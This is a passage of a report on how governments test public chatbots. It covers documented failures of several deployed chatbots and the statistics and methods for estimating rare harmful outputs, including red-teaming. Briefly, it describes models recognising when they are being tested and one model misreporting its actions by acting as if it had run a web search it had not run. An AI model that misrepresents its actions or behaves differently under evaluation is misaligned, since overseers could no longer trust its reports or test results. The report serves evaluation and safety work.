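Scripted prompts alone would have made the travel planner look almost free of risk. For the television guide, ordinary users encountered more problems than the red team did. The scores come from a small trial, with only 16 scripted prompts across the three tasks, so they are little help in judging which method is best. But they suggest that a good result on one kind of test is weak evidence of how a system will do on the others.

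The pilot also had trouble with marking. Seven people annotated 508 conversations. When they judged whether a chatbot had broken its rules, either by revealing forbidden content or by withholding permitted content, they recorded 185 yeses, 445 noes and 111 cases they could not decide. The calibrated results contain 49 yeses and 218 noes. Yeses made up 29 percent of the definite verdicts before calibration and 18 percent after it. Some of the difference may come from which conversations were included, since the calibrated set is much smaller, but a gap that wide could easily change whether a department passes or fails a chatbot.

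### GOV.UK Chat

The British government has published more about testing its chatbot than most agencies have about theirs. GOV.UK Chat answers questions from official guidance, much as the benefits chatbot would. According to the Government Digital Service's *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024), before showing it to the public, the team tested it in three internal phases, including a red-teaming exercise with colleagues from across government. Experts graded the answers at each stage. A dozen users then tried the chatbot, followed by 1,000.

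The Government Digital Service's *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) lists six criteria for judging answers: whether they stick to the retrieved pages, address the question, get the facts right, include all necessary details, stay consistent, and avoid inappropriate content. The team uses a language model to assess routine changes and experts to study real conversations. It tests each component as well as the whole system, using publicly documented code called *govuk-chat-evaluation*. Testing the components separately helps staff find the cause of an error. Liu and colleagues traced the failures in their own test and attributed 72 percent to retrieval.

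Two public pilots provided most of the numbers:

| | Website pilot | App pilot |
|---|---|---|
| Users | 10,136 | 641 |
| Questions asked | 23,838 | 2,670 |
| Answers the team reviewed for quality | 1,084 | 1,338 |

Accuracy rose from 76 percent in the earliest benchmark to 90 percent in the latest. Assessors counted an answer as accurate only if it met all the standards of published guidance, and many answers failed because they covered only part of the question. The chatbot now answers 88 percent of the questions within its scope. If the 90 percent applies to the questions it answers, about 79 of every 100 questions within its scope get an accurate answer.

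The Government Digital Service also counted 508 attempts by the public to trick the chatbot into an inappropriate or harmful response, and reported that its safeguards stopped them all. This is encouraging, though the count would not include attempts that nobody recognized. The team also brought in the AI Security Institute, the British government's specialist testers, to attack the system.

The figures are much less informative about harm, because Government Digital Service did not report how many of the inaccurate answers would have cost someone money and how many merely left out a useful link. If one in 1,000 of a chatbot's answers were harmful, the 1,084 answers that the team scored from the website pilot would be expected to include about one, and might well include none. The government judged the results good enough to go ahead, and launched GOV.UK Chat in its app on 14 May 2026, according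 to Public Sector Network's *AI is exposing the organisation*.

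## What deployed government chatbots got wrong

American agencies have published much less about their tests than the GOV.UK Chat team has, so the public has usually learned about failures from reporters. Five chatbots are documented well enough to compare. Nearly all their known failures were common and appeared in answers to simple questions about the chatbot's main subject.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

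New York City launched its MyCity chatbot in October 2023 to explain city rules to business owners. It ran on Microsoft's AI service and drew on more than 2,000 city web pages.

News coverage of the chatbot describes no test before launch. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* quotes a recording of a March 2024 panel, which is the best evidence of how the city prepared. Rakesh Malhotra, whose company worked on the chatbot, said that talks with the city's small-business commissioner, Kevin Kim, always came back to "How do we get to yes?" Kim said that the chatbot had already "garnered trust". He also said "That can't happen to government" about an Air Canada chatbot that had misinformed a customer about refunds.

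Later that month, The Markup and THE CITY, two nonprofit newsrooms, reported that the chatbot was already giving wrong answers about the law. It had told them that employers could take a cut of their workers' tips, that shops could refuse cash, and that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with housing vouchers. All three are illegal in New York, with rare exceptions for vouchers. The chatbot also failed to give the correct minimum wage. The following week, Offenhartz (2024) reported in *New York City’s AI chatbot* that a single day of questions had produced more errors. The chatbot suggested that an employer could fire a worker for complaining about sexual harassment, and that a restaurant could serve cheese with rat bites if it told the customers.

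Mayor Eric Adams admitted that the chatbot was "wrong in some areas" but kept it online. He argued that people develop technology by letting users find the problems, and that "only those who are fearful" would run away from it. Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called this approach "reckless and irresponsible".

Adams was partly right, because residents ask questions that no tester thinks of. The GOV.UK Chat team also learned a good deal from public pilots, but it had already tested its chatbot internally and with small groups of users.

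Correcting a chatbot after its public release also works only if somebody notices the mistakes. A café owner who reads that he may keep part of his workers' tips has no reason to press the feedback button, because the answer is clear and welcome. He may learn that it is wrong only when an employee files a complaint. MyCity's chatbot had been open for five months when Kim praised it, so either users had not reported its errors or the reports had not reached him.

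The city's technology office defended the chatbot by saying that it had given thousands of people accurate answers, according to Engadget's *NYC's business chatbot is reportedly doling out dangerously inaccurate information* (2024). But a chatbot that got one in five of 10,000 questions wrong would still have given 8,000 accurate answers, so the number of accurate answers alone doesn't show that a chatbot is reliable.

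After the reports, the city labeled the chatbot more prominently as a beta product and told visitors not to use its answers as legal or professional advice. The Markup then asked the chatbot whether it was suitable for professional business advice, and it replied that it was. The city also improved some answers and seems to have narrowed the questions the chatbot would accept.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and decided to end it, a small saving toward closing a large budget gap. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) reports that building its foundations cost nearly $600,000, but the cost of running it remains unclear. By 4 February, more than two years after the chatbot's beta test began, the city had taken it down and posted a notice that the "beta test has ended".

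A proper test would have cost far less than building the chatbot. If city staff had written 200 questions with correct answers, at 20 minutes each, and marked the replies, at three minutes each, the work would have taken about 77 hours. At $60 an hour, that is about $4,600, or less than 1 percent of the reported building cost. Even 20 questions would probably have exposed a chatbot that was wrong about tips, cash and the minimum wage.

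The testing that OMB requires for high-impact AI would therefore almost certainly have found these errors, but probably no rule would have required that testing. OMB's memoranda don't bind cities, and a chatbot that only gives information may fall outside both the federal high-impact category and the review of New York's new Office of Algorithmic Accountability.

### CAL FIRE's wildfire chatbot

California's fire protection agency, CAL FIRE, launched a chatbot called Ask CAL FIRE in May 2025, before peak wildfire season. The governor of California promised "quick, reliable answers" in *California launches new AI-powered chatbot that provides wildfire resources in 70 languages* (2025). Citibot, a South Carolina company, built the chatbot, which draws on CAL FIRE's two websites.

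The fire agency did test its chatbot. Issac Sanchez, its deputy chief of communications, said he and a team of about four had typed in questions they expected from the public. That was a sensible start, but such a small team could hardly have checked the answers in 70 languages. Staff also tend to use the agency's own terms, which the public may not.

Reporters at CalMatters, which now owns The Markup, found that answers from the California fire protection agency's chatbot depended heavily on how a question was worded. It listed supplies when they asked what to put in an "evacuation kit", but when they asked about a "go bag" or a "fire preparedness kit", it sent them to another website or said it wasn't sure. Two of the three terms that failed appear on the site the chatbot was supposed to draw on, according to The Markup's *California's fire protection agency made an AI chatbot* (2025).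 The site's pages were therefore not the problem for those two terms, but an outsider can't tell whether the fault lay in retrieval, the model or the instructions.

The chatbot could not give any information about evacuation orders. When asked who issues them, it sometimes correctly named law enforcement and sometimes said it didn't know. It also reported that the Ranch Fire in San Bernardino County was 50 percent contained, but that figure was six days old, and the fire was by then 85 percent contained.

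The reporters did not count any of these answers as incorrect, and the chatbot gave the date of its containment figure. The delay made this fire look worse than it was, but if a fire had broken through its containment lines during those six days, the same delay could have led a family to stay home.

CAL FIRE responded by reading people's queries and correcting the chatbot's answers. By mid-June, for example, it was able to explain what it could help with, which it had failed to do in early May. Sanchez agreed that people could reasonably expect the chatbot to answer questions about evacuations, and asked the public to "be patient".

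California's current rules might not have made much difference, because each department still chooses its own test questions and pass mark. A test in which four colleagues type in the questions they expect could well satisfy the rules.

Daniel Ho, a Stanford law professor who studies government AI, told the reporters that an agency should set its performance criteria before it chooses a vendor, ideally with an independent party writing them. This would have helped CAL FIRE, because any list of what a wildfire chatbot must do would put evacuation orders near the top, and the agency could have asked each bidder to show that its chatbot could handle them. Mila Gascó-Hernandez of the University at Albany recommended having members of the public try the system before launch, and they would probably have typed "go bag" early on.

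The old containment figure is harder to catch, because a tester who asks about a fire on the day the chatbot's index is updated will get the right number. The tester has to ask about the same fire again a few days later and compare the answer with the live incident page.

### Alaska's probate assistant

As far as is known, the Alaska court system tested its chatbot more carefully than the other four agencies did. In January 2026 it released the Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA), which answers questions about probate, the court process for passing on a dead person's property. LawDroid, a legal technology company, built AVA with an initial grant from the National Center for State Courts.

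The team wrote 91 questions, asked AVA each one, recorded the reply, and judged how accurate and clear it was. LawDroid then revised the system and the team tested it again, according to Court Leader's Advantage's *February 17th, 2026, Court Leader’s Advantage Podcast Episode* (2026). Some questions use a court clerk's vocabulary, such as one about the right "venue/district" for an estate case. Others are closer to what a grieving relative would type, such as "My mom died and I don't know what to do," the first question in the shorter list, Court Leader's *AVA Test Questions* (2026).

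These questions exposed serious faults before the public could see them. Cyberjustice Laboratory's *AI as a Gateway to Justice* describes how AVA inferred incorrect legal principles. When the team asked where to get legal help, AVA suggested the alumni network of Alaska's law school, but Alaska has no law school. AVA was supposed to use only the court's own material, but it kept inventing information with every model the team tried.

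People who tried AVA also complained about its condolences, because they were already hearing condolences from everyone in their lives. The team removed most of them. A caseworker checking replies against an answer sheet would not have marked the condolences as errors, which is a good reason to include real users in testing.

The team vetted all the source material in advance and restricted AVA to the court's probate pages. It also lowered its goal for the chatbot. NBC News' *Alaska's court system built an AI chatbot. It didn't go smoothly* (2026) quotes the courts' administrative director, Stacey Marz, as saying that the original goal was to match the help a human facilitator gives. The team no longer had confidence that a chatbot could do that. The project was planned for three months but took more than 15.

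The full 91-question test was too slow to keep repeating because people had to review every answer. The team cut the list to 16 questions, including some AVA had previously got wrong, some complicated ones and some that people would probably ask often. As a hypothetical example, if a lawyer took 15 minutes to check each answer, 91 answers would take about 23 hours and 16 would take four.

The short list is a good way to check whether a new model has brought back an old fault. It is much weaker evidence of how well AVA will answer new questions, because LawDroid had spent months improving the answers to the original 91. The team could have tested this by keeping 20 questions back from LawDroid and using them only once, just before launch.

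Even after careful testing, the court kept a warning to users that AVA may make mistakes, because no system can guarantee perfect answers in every situation, according to Thomson Reuters Institute's *When courts meet GenAI* (2026). Each answer links to the court pages behind it. The court keeps transcripts of users' questions and may let an outside organization audit them and publish a report, according to the Alaska Court System's *Alaska Virtual Assistant (AVA)* page. An audit of real conversations would be the first good evidence of AVA's failure rate.

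OMB's rules don't apply to state courts, but Alaska's test would easily have met them, and so would asking the 16 questions once.

### America.gov

The General Services Administration (GSA) runs America.gov, which opened on 29 September 2026. The White House's National Design Studio built it using Google's Gemini and Elon Musk's Grok. It covers about 29,000 government websites. If GSA had tested it with one question per site and spent three minutes checking each answer, the checking would have taken 1,450 hours, or about eight months of one person's time.

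FedScoop's *Trump launches AI-fueled America.gov in bid to tie government services together* (2026) mentions live demonstrations by two senior officials but no testing. M-25-21 doesn't require agencies to publish test results or impact assessments, so GSA may have tested or assessed America.gov without publishing the results.

On its first day, the America.gov chatbot told reporters that Joe Biden had won the 2020 election, but within hours it began refusing to discuss politics. *America.gov AI chatbot contradicted Trump, then dodged politics* (Stan, 2026) cites an Associated Press report that the site started declining "political questions" while President Trump was still speaking at the launch.

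The chatbot's change from answering to refusing was inconsistent. *Trump's AI bot gives mixed answers on 2020 election, Jan. 6* (Lotz, 2026) reports that when Axios staff asked the same questions on the morning of 30 September, Lotz and an editor in New Jersey got refusals, while the chatbot told a colleague in Arkansas that Biden had won. By that afternoon, Lotz was again getting answers like those from the launch. The Straits Times reported that, on the same day, the chatbot still contradicted Trump's claim that inflation under Biden was the worst ever.

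The White House did not explain any of this beyond promising to keep updating the site, and GSA did not immediately answer questions about the chatbot's guardrails. Outside experts offered Axios several possible causes:

- The questions may lie so close to the limit of what the model considers too political that chance decides the result.
- Gemini and Grok may treat the questions differently.
- Some users may have received stored copies of earlier answers.
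- Someone may have written guardrails to suit the president or his party.

A new instruction could have started the refusals, but it doesn't easily explain why some people still got answers. Chance or a difference between the two models explains that better. The answer on inflation was still available, which also counts against a simple rule to protect the president, though not against a narrower rule about elections.

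Storing answers can also spread factual errors. America.gov may keep a response for up to two hours and reuse it when someone enters the same prompt. Suppose the chatbot gives the wrong Medicare deadline once in 1,000 tries. If that answer is stored, everyone who types the exact same question over the next two hours could get it, rather than about one in 1,000 of them. Storage can also mislead testers, because someone who asks the same question five times in ten minutes may see one stored answer five times. GSA's testers would need to turn storage off to measure how much the answers vary, then turn it back on to check what the public sees.

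America.gov's refusals to name the winner of an election show that two people could ask it the same question on the same morning and get different answers. These refusals were not harmful outputs, since no one loses money because of them, but the same inconsistency would matter a great deal if people were asking when to enroll in Medicare.

There is less evidence about ordinary accuracy. The Digital Democracy Institute of the Americas, quoted by The Straits Times, found the first day's answers generally well supported by government records. Gounder, a doctor and CBS News correspondent, asked 37 questions about autism, vaccines and other health subjects, and the chatbot got some right and some wrong. She chose the subjects herself, so her results don't give an overall failure rate. But GSA could have found wrong answers with a similarly small test.

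The refusals may also conflict with M-26-04, which requires the language models agencies buy to respond truthfully to requests for facts. "Who won in 2020?" is such a request, and a refusal doesn't answer it. However, the memorandum imposes this requirement through contracts with vendors. If government staff wrote the instruction to avoid elections, Google and xAI, the company behind Grok, would not have broken any promise. It was also unclear at launch how the government had obtained the models, and the White House did not immediately answer FedScoop's questions about the contracts.

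GSA could argue that America.gov is not yet high-impact, because it gives information and agencies don't base decisions on its answers. That argument will be much harder to make in 2027, when people are due to start enrolling in Medicare through the site. The executive order that Trump signed at the launch gives OMB 90 days, until late December 2026, to tell agencies how to connect their services. The order covers online services with more than 100,000 users a year, except tax filing. GSA will have to decide whether to retest the site as a high-impact system.

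Required testing would probably have caught the wrong health answers if it had included health questions, and asking the same questions repeatedly might have revealed the inconsistent refusals. But if staff changed the instructions during the launch event, no earlier test could have covered the new version, and they would have had to rerun the questions that afternoon.

### OPM's workforce-data chatbot

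On 7 October 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) released FWD Chat, which answers questions about the federal workforce, such as the average salary in each state. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 turns each question into a SQL database query. The software runs the query on OPM's data, and the chatbot reports the result with a short description.

OPM had people outside the project try its chatbot before opening it to everyone as a beta. Abigail Haddad, a data scientist who took part, repeated one of her test queries after the release and got a better result, according to FedScoop's *OPM launches beta AI chatbot for federal workforce data* (2026). Adam Starr, the agency's chief information officer, asked users to try to break the chatbot and submit feedback.

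The failures reported so far for the Office of Personnel Management (OPM) chatbot are questions it can't answer. It can't combine separate data tables. Bernhard Kluger, a former OPM official, asked it how many probationary employees the government had dismissed in 2025 and got no answer. OPM planned to collect feedback for a month, and it updates the chatbot twice a month.

FWD Chat lets users open a menu under each answer and read the exact query that produced it, a safeguard that the other four chatbots lack. If someone asks how many people the government hired last year, the chatbot might count by calendar year or by the government's fiscal year, which starts in October. Both totals would look equally believable, but anyone who reads SQL could see which dates the query used. Most people can't read SQL, but the journalists and researchers who use workforce data often can. A benefits chatbot's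 advice doesn't come from a query, so the nearest equivalent would be to display the official sentence that each answer relies on.

Starr said OPM was watching error messages and unanswered questions especially closely, but those are the easiest failures to notice. A wrong total that looks right produces no error message, and most users will not report it because they will not know it is wrong. OPM could check for such errors by having its analysts write their own queries for a random sample of questions and compare their totals with the chatbot's.

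Adams and Starr both relied on the public to find faults, but Starr had much better reason to. Someone who gets a wrong average salary from FWD Chat may have to correct a report, while a business owner who follows wrong advice about wages may have to pay a fine. FWD Chat would also not count as high-impact on any ordinary reading of the term, so OPM did not have to test it under M-25-21. Its errors could do more harm once OPM connects it to America.gov as planned, because people there may take its totals as official without opening the query.

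### Whether the failures were rare

For each of the main failures, there is a simple test that would probably have found it:

| Chatbot | Failure | Simplest test |
|---|---|---|
| MyCity | Wrong about tips, cash and the minimum wage | Ask each question once |
| MyCity | Changing answers on whether tenants can withhold rent | Ask the same question several times |
| Ask CAL FIRE | No information on evacuation orders | Ask once |
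| Ask CAL FIRE | No list of supplies for a "go bag" | Ask in four different wordings |
| Ask CAL FIRE | Containment figure six days old | Ask again a few days later and check the live page |
| AVA | Invented a law school | Ask once, as the team did before launch |
| America.gov | Wrong answers on health | Ask a few dozen health questions |
| America.gov | Answered some users on the 2020 election and refused others | Ask repeatedly with stored answers turned off |
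| FWD Chat | Could not count dismissed probationary employees | Ask once |

None of these tests needs special access or technical skill, except turning off America.gov's stored answers. A few dozen ordinary questions, some of them repeated and reworded, would have exposed nearly everything in the table. Finding the old containment figure and any changes staff made to America.gov after it opened would have required testing on more than one day.

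However, the published record is bound to look like this because of how people found the failures. Reporters and small test teams typically ask tens of questions, so they find common faults. They may also choose questions they expect the chatbot to get wrong, and they rarely publish how many they asked, so nobody can calculate a failure rate from their stories. A reporter who asks 40 questions would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers. All five chatbots could have faults that rare, and a person harmed by one might never learn that the chatbot's answer was wrong.

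## How many tests it takes to find a rare harmful output

A reporter who asks a chatbot 40 questions has about a 4 percent chance of seeing a fault that occurs once in 1,000 answers. An agency that asks 500 questions has about a 39 percent chance, so it will still probably miss the fault and launch the chatbot with it.

### The chance of seeing at least one failure

Suppose a chatbot gives a harmful answer with probability p each time someone asks a question, and no answer affects any other. One answer is harmless with probability 1 − p. Two in a row are harmless with probability (1 − p) × (1 − p), and n in a row with probability (1 − p)^n. In every other case, the test shows at least one failure:

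chance of at least one failure = 1 − (1 − p)^n

If one in 10,000 of the benefits chatbot's answers is harmful, its 1,000,000 answers a year will include about 100 harmful ones, or about two a week. A test of 500 questions has only about a 5 percent chance (1 − 0.9999^500) of producing a harmful answer, so the department will probably see no failures and launch the chatbot.

To find the number of tests that gives a 95 percent chance of seeing a failure, set (1 − p)^n equal to 0.05 and solve for n:

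n = ln 0.05 ÷ ln(1 − p)

The natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3, and ln(1 − p) is very close to −p when p is small. The number of tests needed is therefore about 3 ÷ p, or 30,000 if one output in 10,000 is harmful.

| Failure rate | Harmful answers a year | Chance that 500 tests show one | Chance that 2,000 tests show one | Tests for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 99% | Nearly 100% | 300 |
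| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 39% | 86% | 3,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 5% | 18% | 30,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 0.5% | 2% | 300,000 |

### What a clean test shows

The same equation implies that if n tests show no failures, the true failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, with 95 percent confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three. If the benefits chatbot gives no harmful answers to 500 test questions, the rule puts its failure rate below about 0.6 percent, which still allows up to about 6,000 harmful answers a year.

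A chatbot with a failure rate above 0.6 percent would show at least one failure in 95 or more of every 100 such tests. The true number of failures could be 6,000, 60 or none, and the department can't tell which from this test.

The rule is a poor approximation below about 30 tests. When 20 test questions produce no harmful answers, an exact calculation gives an upper limit of 14 percent, or about 140,000 harmful answers a year.

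Finding one failure doesn't establish the failure rate precisely either. In the thorough version of the hypothetical impact assessment, caseworkers found one harmful answer in 2,000 fresh questions, which suggests 500 harmful answers a year. The 95 percent confidence interval is about 13 to 2,800 a year.

Estimating a failure rate precisely requires observing many failures. The standard error of a small failure rate is about √(p ÷ n), where p is the rate and n is the number of tests. Estimating a rate of one in 10,000 with a standard error of a tenth of its value therefore takes one million tests, as many questions as the chatbot gets in a year. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2026) does the same calculation for a rate of one in 100,000 and gets ten million.

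### When the grader misses failures

These figures all assume that the grader recognizes every harmful answer. If the grader misses one in five, a failure rate of one in 10,000 looks like one in 12,500, and a 95 percent chance of catching a failure takes about 37,500 tests instead of 30,000. A test of 500 questions that finds no harmful answers would then be compatible with 7,500 harmful answers a year.

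Marking 30,000 answers by hand at three minutes each would take 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of one caseworker's time, and cost $90,000 at $60 an hour. An automated grader is much more practical, even though it requires more tests. But the department has to know what share of harmful answers the grader misses, and it could find out by planting 100 harmful answers of its own among the replies.

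### Why real tests are worth less than the formula suggests

The formula treats every test as independent, but real faults cluster. Kim and colleagues took nine school arithmetic problems and made about 100,000 versions of each by changing the names and numbers. A few values caused most of the errors. On a problem about juggling balls, 82 percent of one model's failures occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

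A benefits chatbot could easily have a fault that affects only one question. Suppose it always gives harmful advice on that question, which makes up one in 10,000 of the questions residents ask, and never on any other. Its overall failure rate is then one in 10,000. The department draws 300 of the residents' questions at random and asks each one 100 times, for 30,000 replies. If every reply had an independent one in 10,000 chance of being harmful, the department would have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. Here it has only about a 3 percent chance, because the test can find the fault only if that one question is among the 300.

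Repeating a test helps when the same question sometimes gets a good answer and sometimes a bad one. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave five small models 313 requests for harmful help. With randomness turned off, Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers turned randomness on and sampled 10,000 replies to each request, 74 percent got at least one harmful reply. Innocent-looking changes in wording could also shift the probability of a harmful reply by several orders of magnitude.

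People asking about food assistance are not seeking help with wrongdoing, so those percentages don't apply to a benefits office. The department still learns more about its overall failure rate by testing new questions than by repeating old ones. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) explores a compromise that uses the first few results to decide which questions to repeat.

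Test questions also differ from real ones. The best evidence on how much this matters comes from an OpenAI study, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026), which covers about 1.3 million conversations. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They then counted how often the replies showed each of 20 kinds of misbehavior and compared those rates with the rates after release.

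When the frequency of a misbehavior changed by at least half between models, the replayed conversations correctly predicted the direction of the change 92 percent of the time. A set of deliberately difficult prompts did so 54 percent of the time on the same categories, which is close to chance. A department may therefore learn less about its failure rate from writing 500 difficult questions than from taking 500 from its call log.

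Even estimates based on real conversations can be wrong. Williams and colleagues' worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was of how often it would use the web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had run a search. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Most of the error came from differences between the test setup and the live system. Without those differences, their largest error would have been about 2.5-fold. A department that tests a copy of its chatbot with a slightly different filter or an older index could be just as wrong.

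OpenAI now uses this method in its own safety reviews, according to its *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), so a vendor might offer such a forecast to an agency. The forecast would be weak evidence about the benefits chatbot because the ChatGPT conversations in the study exclude business accounts and traffic from other companies' software, and an agency's chatbot would normally reach the model through such software.

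The chatbot may also lose track of something a claimant told it earlier in a long conversation. Suppose 5 percent of the benefits chatbot's answers come after the tenth message, and one in 1,000 of those is harmful. That makes 50 harmful answers a year, and the department would not find them with single-question tests, however many it ran. There is little evidence on how often chatbots lose track of earlier messages. Williams and colleagues saw no meaningful improvement in their forecasts when they simulated several further turns, but those experiments were preliminary, and the conversations they used already included the earlier messages.

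Models can often distinguish tests from real use. Williams and colleagues showed GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from a test. It correctly identified 98.9 to 100 percent of the conventional tests and misclassified 5.38 percent of real conversations as tests. Exam-style questions were among the main clues. In tests designed to elicit misbehavior, the model's written reasoning mentioned being evaluated in 1.2 to 26.8 percent of runs, compared with 0.018 percent in real use.

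A model that recognizes a test may not behave differently, and there is no obvious reason it would give wrong deadlines only to real claimants. It might still answer more carefully when a question looks like a test. For a benefits office, this is probably the least serious of the four problems and the easiest to fix, because the office can test with residents' own questions and leave the spelling mistakes in.

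### What red-teaming adds

When harmful answers are rare, a chatbot will answer nearly all randomly sampled questions correctly. Red-teamers can instead focus on topics where they suspect it fails. For example, a caseworker who suspects that a benefits chatbot mishandles severance pay might spend an afternoon asking it 20 awkward questions on the subject and get 15 harmful answers. If the chatbot's overall failure rate is one in 10,000, a random test of 500 questions would find no harmful answers about 19 times in 20.

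But 15 out of 20 doesn't show how often the system will fail in use, because residents may hardly ever ask about severance. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) point out in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* that automated red-teaming has the same weakness, since it reveals where and how a model fails but not how likely those failures are. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) explain in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* that a search can also turn up failures too rare to matter, or miss ones that do matter by looking in the wrong place.

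The department can estimate the overall rate if it has a log of real questions. Suppose 1 percent of the questions in the log mention severance pay. Staff draw 1,000 of those at random, put them to the chatbot, and find ten harmful answers, a failure rate of 1 percent. Across all questions, the rate of harmful answers about severance pay is therefore 0.01 × 0.01, or one in 10,000. That comes to about 100 harmful answers a year, with a 95 percent interval of roughly 48 to 183. If staff had instead drawn 1,000 questions from the whole log, they would have expected to find only 0.1 such failures.

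This takes about 50 hours of marking and a log of at least 100,000 questions, but no special access. The result is only a minimum for the chatbot as a whole, because it doesn't include faults the red team never suspected.

### Estimating rare failures with access to the model

The severance calculation is a simple case of importance sampling, which means testing more heavily where failures are likely and giving each failure there less weight to compensate. The weight is the probability of a case in real use divided by its probability in the test. The department's test drew severance questions 100 times as often as residents ask them, so each failure on those questions had a weight of 1/100.

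Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, applied the idea to very small models, with one to four layers. They tested methods for estimating how often random strings of text would make a model output one particular token (a word or piece of a word). They ran about 4.3 billion random strings to measure the true probabilities, which lay between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 strings.

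Their importance sampling methods used the model's gradients, which show how changing each part of the input would affect the output, to find strings more likely to produce the token. They also tried activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any string that produces the token. This method records the model's internal values just before it chooses a token, splits each recording into two parts, and combines every first part with every second part, assuming that the two vary independently. So 65,000 recordings can yield about four billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token.

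Importance sampling gave better estimates than the other approach, and both beat plain random sampling. But harmful advice rarely depends on one fixed word, and residents' questions aren't random strings. Both approaches also need access to the model's internals, so an agency that could only query the model couldn't have used either. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), a successor that samples from a model's internal values, has the same drawback.

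Angell and colleagues estimated the rate by first making harmful replies more common. They added a vector to the model's internal values, sampled replies from the altered model, and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. Their estimates matched those from brute-force sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer replies, and 500 replies were enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. The method also worked for made-up facts, which are closer to a benefits office's problem, but the researchers tested that on only 20 leading questions.

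The main danger is that the altered model makes different mistakes from the original. A model altered to invent deadlines might never make the original's rare error about household size. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes how an estimate can become unreliable when the altered model seldom produces one of the original's failures, because the few examples that appear get very large weights.

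Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, start with two versions of a model, from before and after a round of safety training. In their main example, the training taught a model to compare secret codes without leaking information. Two thousand tries with each version typically produced no failures, which wasn't enough to tell whether the training had helped. Direct sampling took a few hundred thousand tries to answer that question.

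ALE instead runs the effect of the training in reverse, past the untrained version, until failures become common. In the example, 124 of 1,024 tries failed. ALE uses the probabilities of the words in those failures to calculate how fast the failure rate falls on the way back toward the real model, then extends that trend to estimate the real rate. In 37 of 41 cases, the estimate was within a factor of three of the measured value. About 1,000 marked replies were enough to estimate rates as low as one in 100,000.

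ALE needs both versions of the model and the full list of probabilities for every next token. A vendor that trained the model has these, and a department that runs a downloadable model might too, but nobody can get them through a chat page. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) leaves the model unaltered and devotes more of the sampling to half-written replies that seem to be heading toward the rare event. An agency that can only send questions and read finished replies can't use this method, because it requires control over how the model generates text.

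### Estimating rare failures with queries alone

An agency with only query access has fewer options, and each has a serious limitation.

Jones and colleagues, most of whom work at Anthropic, forecast rare behavior from the questions most likely to produce it. They estimate each question's probability p of getting a harmful reply and convert it to a score, −log(−log p). They then plot the ten highest scores against the logarithm of the number of questions it takes to find a score that high. The points tend to fall near a straight line, which they extend to the number of questions asked in real use. When they used 900 questions to predict the highest probability among 90,000, 86 percent of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten.

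Most of the experiments used probabilities read directly from the model, but a smaller one sampled 100 to 500 replies per question, which an agency could also do. With 1,000 questions and 100 replies each, the agency would need to grade 100,000 replies. If none were harmful, it would have no points from which to draw the line. An error of a factor of ten in either direction would also mean that a forecast of 100 harmful answers a year could stand for anything from 10 to 1,000. The forecast also assumes that test questions and real ones come from the same source.

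Kim and colleagues' method looks more promising for benefits rules. It starts with random versions of a question, then tests the details that appear in failures more heavily in the next round. Like other importance sampling methods, it reweights the results at the end. A department could write a template such as "I was laid off in [month] with [number] weeks of severance and live in [state]" and use software to fill in the blanks and work out the correct answer.

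At best, the method needed 156 times fewer tests than random sampling, but most of the gains were under tenfold. The researchers also had the models answer each question several times and used the majority answer, whereas residents get one reply. They expect smaller gains without voting. The method also can't learn anything until it finds a failure. With ten rounds of 500 questions, the smallest size in the study, there would be only a 39 percent chance of finding a failure in a chatbot that fails once in 10,000 answers.

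Eshra and colleagues estimate the probability of a rare event by breaking it into a series of less rare ones. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.6 for extremely long replies by sending it short strings of random tokens and keeping the 10 percent that produced the longest replies. They then tried variations on those strings, again kept the top 10 percent, and continued until many replies passed 20,000 tokens. They made three such cuts, and 33.5 percent of the replies in the final round passed 20,000 tokens, so the estimated probability is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about one in 3,000. The estimate took 3,700 queries.

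This method would be hard to adapt to benefits advice. Length is easy to measure at every stage, but a wrong filing deadline does not develop through slightly wrong versions that testers could measure. The rate also applies only to those artificial strings, and Eshra and colleagues say their figures do not estimate how often the behavior occurs in real use.

An outside tester could also test a model on public chat data. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, Sheahan and Carroll (2026) had five OpenAI models write new replies to about 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats from 2023 and 2024. The failure rates were typically within about a factor of three of those in real ChatGPT use. The errors in these estimates were far larger for six categories of failure that the researchers linked to agents, including fabricated facts and concealed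 uncertainty, both of which would worry a benefits office. WildChat also presumably contains few questions about matters such as Ohio's filing deadline.

| Method | Access it needs | Could the benefits department use it with queries alone? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Queries | Yes, with about 30,000 tests for a rate of one in 10,000 |
| Sampling a suspect topic from the log | Queries and a log of real questions | Yes, but only for faults it already suspects |
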